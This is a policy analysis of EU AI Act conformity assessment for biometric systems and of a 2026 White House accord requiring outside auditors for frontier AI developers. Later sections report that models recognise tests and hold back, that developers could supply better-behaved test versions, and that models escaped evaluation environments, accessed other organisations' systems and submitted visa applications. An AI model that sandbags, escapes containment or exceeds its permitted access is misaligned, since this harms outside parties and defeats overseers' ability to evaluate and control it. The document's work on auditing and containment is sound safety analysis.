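In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the development of the standards. If their national members approve a draft at the comment stage, the two bodies can publish it without the usual final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that any comments will wait for the next version and calls the measure exceptional and temporary. This could save months, but a provider could then assess itself against a first edition with known but uncorrected faults.

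Assessors who start now can use other documents. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, has published its *Conformity assessment guideline*. Germany's federal information security office, also called BSI, published a draft audit framework in July, according to usd's *A5* (2026). A planned European standard, prEN 18285, would set out the phases of an assessment and the evidence required for each part of the Act, according to the German engineering association VDE. Assessors can also use ETSI's EN 304 223. None of these gives a provider the right to assess itself, because none is a harmonised standard under the Act.

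### How many notified bodies exist

No official count of notified bodies seems to be public, and the number for biometric systems may be zero. Two firms have come close to becoming notified bodies. The Dutch accreditation council has accredited DEKRA, a German testing company, and the British Standards Institution (BSI in this section) for all three kinds of biometric system. BSI (2026) announced in March that its accreditation was temporary. Singal reported that neither firm had announced by mid-October that it was a notified body.

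Even an accredited firm can't issue the Act's certificates until a member state designates it. Some states were slow to set up the authorities that do this, which the EU gave as one reason for the delay. In July 2026 the Omnibus created a list of codes that defines what each assessor may assess, with one code each for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. Other codes describe the technology, so an assessor of the stadium system would probably apply for the remote identification code and the code for images and video.

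### What BSI's pilot offers

In October 2026 BSI opened a pilot that follows the Annex VII procedure. For the stadium company, BSI would review the documentation and the quality management system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and the datasets. Singal reports that the service counts as preparation until BSI is designated as a notified body. The client gets an outside opinion on what a notified body would probably object to, but not a formal certificate.

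BSI's sales page, *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments*, advertises "Accredited CE certification for high-risk biometric AI systems". Manufacturers use CE marking to declare that a product meets EU rules. A stadium manager could easily take that phrase to mean that BSI already issues the certificate the Act requires. BSI is accredited, but it should state next to that claim that it lacks the designation needed to issue the certificate.

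There are still reasons to buy early. If a notified body finds that the training data breaks the rules, the provider has to retrain the system before it can apply again. A provider that learns this in early 2027 would have time to collect new photographs, but a finding in November could keep the product off the market. An early client may also have a shorter wait if a queue forms. BSI could probably reuse much of the evidence after designation, though a client should get this in writing, along with the price of the formal assessment.

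The case for waiting is that a company assessed now may have to pay again later. BSI's criteria could change when the standards arrive, and a provider that fully applies the standards could then assess itself for free. The company may not even need an assessment. If it lawfully sells one unit of its system before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without a certificate, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

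This exemption could discourage security fixes. A company might lose it by redesigning its system to resist the printed glasses, but would keep it by leaving the weakness alone. The Commission could help by confirming that security fixes don't count as significant changes.

BSI launched two voluntary schemes at the same time. One tests whether a finished application built on a language model works as intended, such as by giving answers that are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic language. The other certifies risk management for a single AI product. Neither measures how often attacks succeed, so a chatbot could score well on correct answers and still leak customer records in response to a cleverly worded request.

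### Whether the postponement was right

The European Parliament and Council argued that providers couldn't comply at a reasonable cost without standards, guidance and national authorities. For biometric systems, the argument about standards is weak, since the Act already says what happens without them. The lack of assessors is a much better reason for delay. If the duty had applied in August 2026 with no notified body in place, a company with a new biometric system could not have assessed the system itself or hired anyone else to do it, so it would have had to keep the product off the market.

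The delay deprives people whose faces these systems scan of 16 months of protection, and every system that goes on sale during those months may qualify for the exemption. It also disadvantages providers that prepared for August 2026, because they paid for work that slower rivals could put off. Some companies may wait again, because a second postponement is easier to request once the first has been granted.

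I think the delay was justified for biometric systems, but only if member states use it to designate assessors. The Omnibus sets a new date for providers but none for member states to have enough notified bodies. The Cyber Resilience Act handles this better by asking member states to strive for enough of them by 11 December 2026, to avoid bottlenecks (Better Regulation, *Article 35 Notification*, 2024).

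### What happened with medical devices

The EU had a similar problem with medical devices. In 2017 it adopted stricter rules and required notified bodies to qualify again under them. The rules took effect in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. By October 2022, according to the Commission, manufacturers had submitted about 8,100 applications and the notified bodies had issued about 2,000 certificates.

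Many older medical devices would have had to leave the market in May 2024, but in 2023 the EU extended their deadlines to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. It extended the deadlines for diagnostic tests in 2022 and again in 2024. Even after deadlines had moved, the Commission expected only 43 notified bodies for devices and 12 for diagnostics, according to Citeline's *Commission Predicts 43 Notified Bodies Under MDR And 12 Under IVDR*.

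Biometric AI could face a similar backlog on a smaller scale. In an invented example, 150 providers need a certificate, and six notified bodies start work in June 2027, each able to finish 15 assessments a year. They would issue about 45 certificates by the 2 December deadline and clear the rest only in early 2029. Starting six months earlier would add another 45 certificates before the deadline. The exemption for systems already on sale should also shorten the queue.

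Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup* that an association of medical-device assessors warned that a shortage of organisations able to review AI devices could hinder the AI Act. The Omnibus now lets some notified bodies for other products, including medical devices, assess the AI in those products if they apply for AI designation by 28 January 2028. This provision doesn't cover the stadium's cameras, which need an assessor designated for biometrics.

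Biometric assessors can't count on lasting demand as medical device assessors could. Most higher-risk medical devices always need a notified body, but providers of biometric systems may assess themselves once the harmonised standards are in place. A firm that hires ten biometric specialists in 2027 could therefore lose much of its compulsory work a year or two later, which gives firms a reason to stay out of the market while the EU needs them.

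## The White House accord: outside auditors for the largest AI developers

EU law will soon require some biometric companies to hire an outside assessor, and the largest American AI developers have promised to hire one even though no law requires them to. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI and the president of OpenAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. The one-page accord concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models.

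### What the companies promised

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord, under which companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control. The examples here use an invented developer whose new model is good at breaking into computers.

| Layer | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
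| Internal controls | Monitor the model during training and use, and keep it out of systems it shouldn't reach | Staff run hacking tests on a network with no internet connection |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | A separate team reads the network logs every week |
| Independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work as intended | An outside firm tries to get a message out of the test network |
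| Independent committee of the board | Receive everyone's reports and make sure the company fixes the problems | Directors ask why a reported gap is still open |

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge of checking compliance, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*. The signatories agreed only that it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time.

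Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to using independent evaluators. The bigger change may be in the administration's attitude. Officials had distrusted the groups best suited to the work because many reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and often favours slower AI development. If that distrust lingers, companies may feel pressure to pass over some of the most experienced evaluators.

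The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies are supposed to have minimum standards for their internal controls and will aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance. The dates are part of a nonbinding agreement, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

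That gives the companies four weeks to hire an auditor, whereas EU banks get up to six months to prepare a threat-led test. The auditor may also arrive a month before there are minimum standards to audit against. If it helps write them in the meantime, it would later be judging its own work.

### What the accord leaves open

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may do the assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1, and discloses that the firm sells this kind of assurance. Stricter rules on who qualifies would probably bring it business, but anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the accord. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, also wants rules for auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026),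 he argues partly that careless firms could otherwise undercut careful ones, as some accountants say has happened with SOC 2.

The accord sets no test method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will write the criteria for their own audits. Those meetings carry a legal risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), because plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing AI companies of coordinating the pace of development.

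Because the accord calls for an "auditor or evaluator", each company can choose between an audit and a hands-on test. The reviewer only has to check whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company defines what they are intended to do. One developer could keep the promise by hiring an accounting firm to check paperwork for two weeks, and another by giving specialists three months with the model.

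The quoted text does not require a company to publish the assessor's findings or show them to the government, so a customer may learn only that an audit took place. Full publication could help attackers, but workable compromises exist. Canada's AI safety institute argues, in a post that the UK AI Security Institute summarises, that evaluators should state their aims and methods clearly while withholding dangerous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks.

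### What outside assessors do now

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic belong to the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how outside assessors check its members' tests and run their own.

Assessors who confirm a developer's tests usually rerun only those with the most important results, such as a score just below a danger threshold. They can also ask whether a test measures the right thing. A model that answers questions about pathogens may know a lot of microbiology without being able to help anyone make a weapon. In a holistic review, they check the developer's reasoning from test results to the release decision for common errors, such as treating a failure to find a danger as proof that none exists. This review relies on documents, which describe how safeguards should work rather than how they perform under attack.

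Independent testers choose their own methods. METR, a research organisation, tests whether models can carry out AI research on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The Forum would let a company's own staff do independent testing if they are separate enough from the team that built the tests. Such testing may be useful, but it wouldn't satisfy the accord's third layer. The Forum's report excludes broader auditing, so it offers the new auditors little guidance on checking a company's controls.

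Outside evaluators often have very little time. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Other evaluations that year, including one by METR, gave outsiders more time and let them read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

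### Government testing

Governments test frontier models under voluntary agreements. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. The UK's institute also relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

In June 2026 Trump ordered a broader scheme. Agencies had 60 days to set up a classified process by which the National Security Agency decides which models the scheme covers, according to Defense One (2026). The order requires no licence or safety test and doesn't let the government stop a release (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*).

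The White House went through the resulting framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but has no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers are unhappy about this. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies would entrench those companies.

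Secrecy makes sense for some tests, since a published list of questions about nerve agents would be dangerous. Government testers may also have classified knowledge that private evaluators lack. But an accord auditor who doesn't know what the agencies tested can't tell which risks are still unexamined.

### What black-box testing can miss

Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* argues that the access an evaluator gets shapes the entire method. Suppose an outside evaluator can only send messages to a developer's model and read its replies, and the model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks. The model may lack the skill, its safety training may make it refuse, a filter may cut off its answers, or it may have recognised the test and held back.

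The developer can help auditors explain a low score without revealing the model's internals. Testing a version that doesn't refuse, with the filters off, would show whether the safeguards caused the score. If that version completes 70% of the tasks, a criminal who gets past the safeguards would have a very capable assistant. The chain of thought may also show that the model was holding back, although it won't necessarily include everything that affects the model's answer.

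Rare behaviour is harder to find by reading replies. If a model starts to answer a request for nerve agent instructions once in 100,000 tries, an evaluator would need about 300,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. With access to the model's word probabilities, the evaluator could calculate from one request how likely the model is to begin with a willing phrase such as "Sure, here are the steps". This method misses willing answers that begin differently, and a willing opening doesn't always lead to useful instructions. With still deeper access, evaluators can study the activity inside the model to find stronger attacks, or train the model further to see how easily it stops refusing.

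Black-box evaluators also have to trust that the model they test is the one the developer releases, since the developer could give them a better-behaved version. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call this the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose diesel engines detected emissions tests and polluted less during them.

More time helps with all of these problems. If one hacking task takes the model two days, an evaluator with five working days can run it, correct a mistake in the setup and run it once more. With a month, the evaluator could write new tasks based on what went wrong.

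### Why companies limit access

The Frontier Model Forum's members want assessors to receive only the information they need, and want training data and model weights protected. *Expanding External Access* reviews the risks behind this caution. Evaluators can use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its size and design. Anyone with a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests could use it for a real cyberattack, and a leaked report on weaknesses in the filters would help others do the same. An evaluator who works for several developers might accidentally carry one company's methods to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time and can delay a release.

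Other industries handle similar risks with reading rooms on the company's premises, background checks, escorts and accounts that expire automatically. An evaluator can also run deeper tests through a special connection without ever receiving the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the audit team, or having an AI model summarise it for them. Someone independent would have to check the summaries, since a model the company chose might leave out something important.

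A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even its owner can't normally look into. It would let two parties run a computation without showing each other their data, so the evaluator could test the model without seeing its weights, and the developer couldn't copy the test questions and train on them. The technology is still slow for very large computations, and current versions need all parties to be online at the same time. On-site rooms are available now, but the company can watch what the assessor opens there, and an assessor who relies on the company's computers has to trust what they display.

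### Proposed minimums and levels

Several proposals would make the accord's promise more precise. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including technical access that is "sufficient" for the characteristics under test. Evaluators can cite this requirement when a developer offers too little access, but the two sides can still disagree about what is sufficient.

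*Expanding External Access* proposes three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about how the developer trained, tested and safeguarded it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
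| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A much more capable model, or a release that depends on the results |

These levels are partly circular, because a developer has to know how capable its model is before it can choose the access needed to find out. The developer could start with AL2 for every new model and drop to AL1 only if early results justify it.

*Frontier AI Auditing* is broader because it covers the whole company. It defines four AI Assurance Levels according to how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusions. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, left OpenAI and in January 2026 launched AVERI, a non-profit that campaigns for outside audits (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026).

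- AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Assessors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. The paper recommends this as a baseline for frontier AI.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential material, take less on trust and examine risks across the company. The paper makes this the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 would go further still, but auditors don't yet have the technology or organisation for it.
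- At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

The accord doesn't set a level, so an assessment weaker than AAL-1 could satisfy it.

The paper also recommends that auditors choose their own criteria, disclose financial ties to the company and observe a waiting period before moving between audit and industry jobs. Findings would expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. An "auditor of auditors", like the board that inspects the auditors of listed American companies, could withdraw a firm's accreditation. The co-authors include people from METR, Apollo, AIUC and UL Solutions, which could all gain from more demand for outside assessment, though the disclosure recommendations would apply to them too.

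Finding qualified auditors may be the hardest problem. AAL-2 needs people who understand AI models, computer security and corporate governance, and the Frontier Model Forum already says that few organisations can do even the model testing rigorously. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that firms form consortia. Accounting firms could examine the board's records while METR or Apollo tests the model, which seems more realistic than expecting one firm to learn all three fields by the end of December.

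### Models that left the test environment

The accord's first layer asks companies to make sure their models don't hack into other systems. Three signatories had disclosed that their models did this during tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents. Business Standard reports that OpenAI's models escaped isolated environments during cybersecurity evaluations. In October, a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, which prompted the task force's first action (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

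An auditor who examined only the products on sale would have missed the escapes from test environments. This is a good argument for company-wide audits that include internal tests and their logs.

The incidents are also a warning to assessors, who may run the same models with fewer safeguards and smaller security teams. If a model escapes in one test run out of 10,000, an assessor who does 50,000 runs has a more than 99% chance of at least one escape. A second barrier that stops 999 of every 1,000 escapes would cut that chance to about 0.5%, but only if the barriers fail independently. They may not, because a model capable enough to get through the first may be better than average at getting through the second.

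Assessors should block outgoing connections at the network level, since telling a model to stay inside the test environment can fail. They should use invented company names and addresses that can't match real ones, because a model told to attack a made-up firm might find a real firm with the same name. Fake passwords, live monitoring and a person who can stop a run at any time would also help.

The contract should settle who warns the victim and who pays if a model escapes. A developer can authorise an assessor to attack its own systems, but not anyone else's. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, provided they follow established best practice. Without that condition, victims could have nobody to hold responsible.

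Assessors could avoid much of the burden by testing inside the developer's own environment. The developer would then be responsible for containment, but the assessor would depend on the company it is assessing and could hardly test the containment without inspecting the network from outside.

### Legal duties to use outsiders

The accord isn't the only source of pressure to bring in outsiders. This was the position in early December 2026.

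| Rule | Status | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
| EU code for general-purpose AI models | Voluntary way of meeting binding duties under the AI Act | Evaluators test models that pose systemic risk |
| Illinois AI safety statute | Law | Audit of the developer |
| California laws on AI auditors | Law | A process for validating auditors |
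| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Independent third-party evaluation |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Draft bill | A section on independent verification |

The EU code comes closest to regulating access. Developers that sign it must give evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, and can meet that duty through best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. *Expanding External Access* proposes matching its three levels to these terms, but regulators needn't adopt the proposal. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception may matter a lot while evaluators are scarce. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, although it later signed the accord.

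Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist yet. California's new laws address that gap by creating a way to validate auditors. Together the two approaches could work, but a developer in Illinois can't count on California's process to supply an auditor in time.

Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June draft, combines independent verification with transparency and whistleblower protection. Whistleblowers could help auditors because they may know about tests missing from the files. The FRONTIER Act shares several of the accord's ideas, including internal risk management and third-party evaluation.

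Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, welcomed the FRONTIER Act in August but argued that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Suppose the invented developer's staff see the model probing the edge of its test network in March but don't write up their safety review until June, after the release. An auditor who arrives in July will find a tidy explanation and may never learn that anyone was worried. MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* quotes Bill Wright of Everpure, who says auditors need records of the training data, how each model changed and what it did after deployment. Everpure sells data storage, so it would benefit if such records were required, but the signatories could start keeping them now, before they have chosen an auditor.
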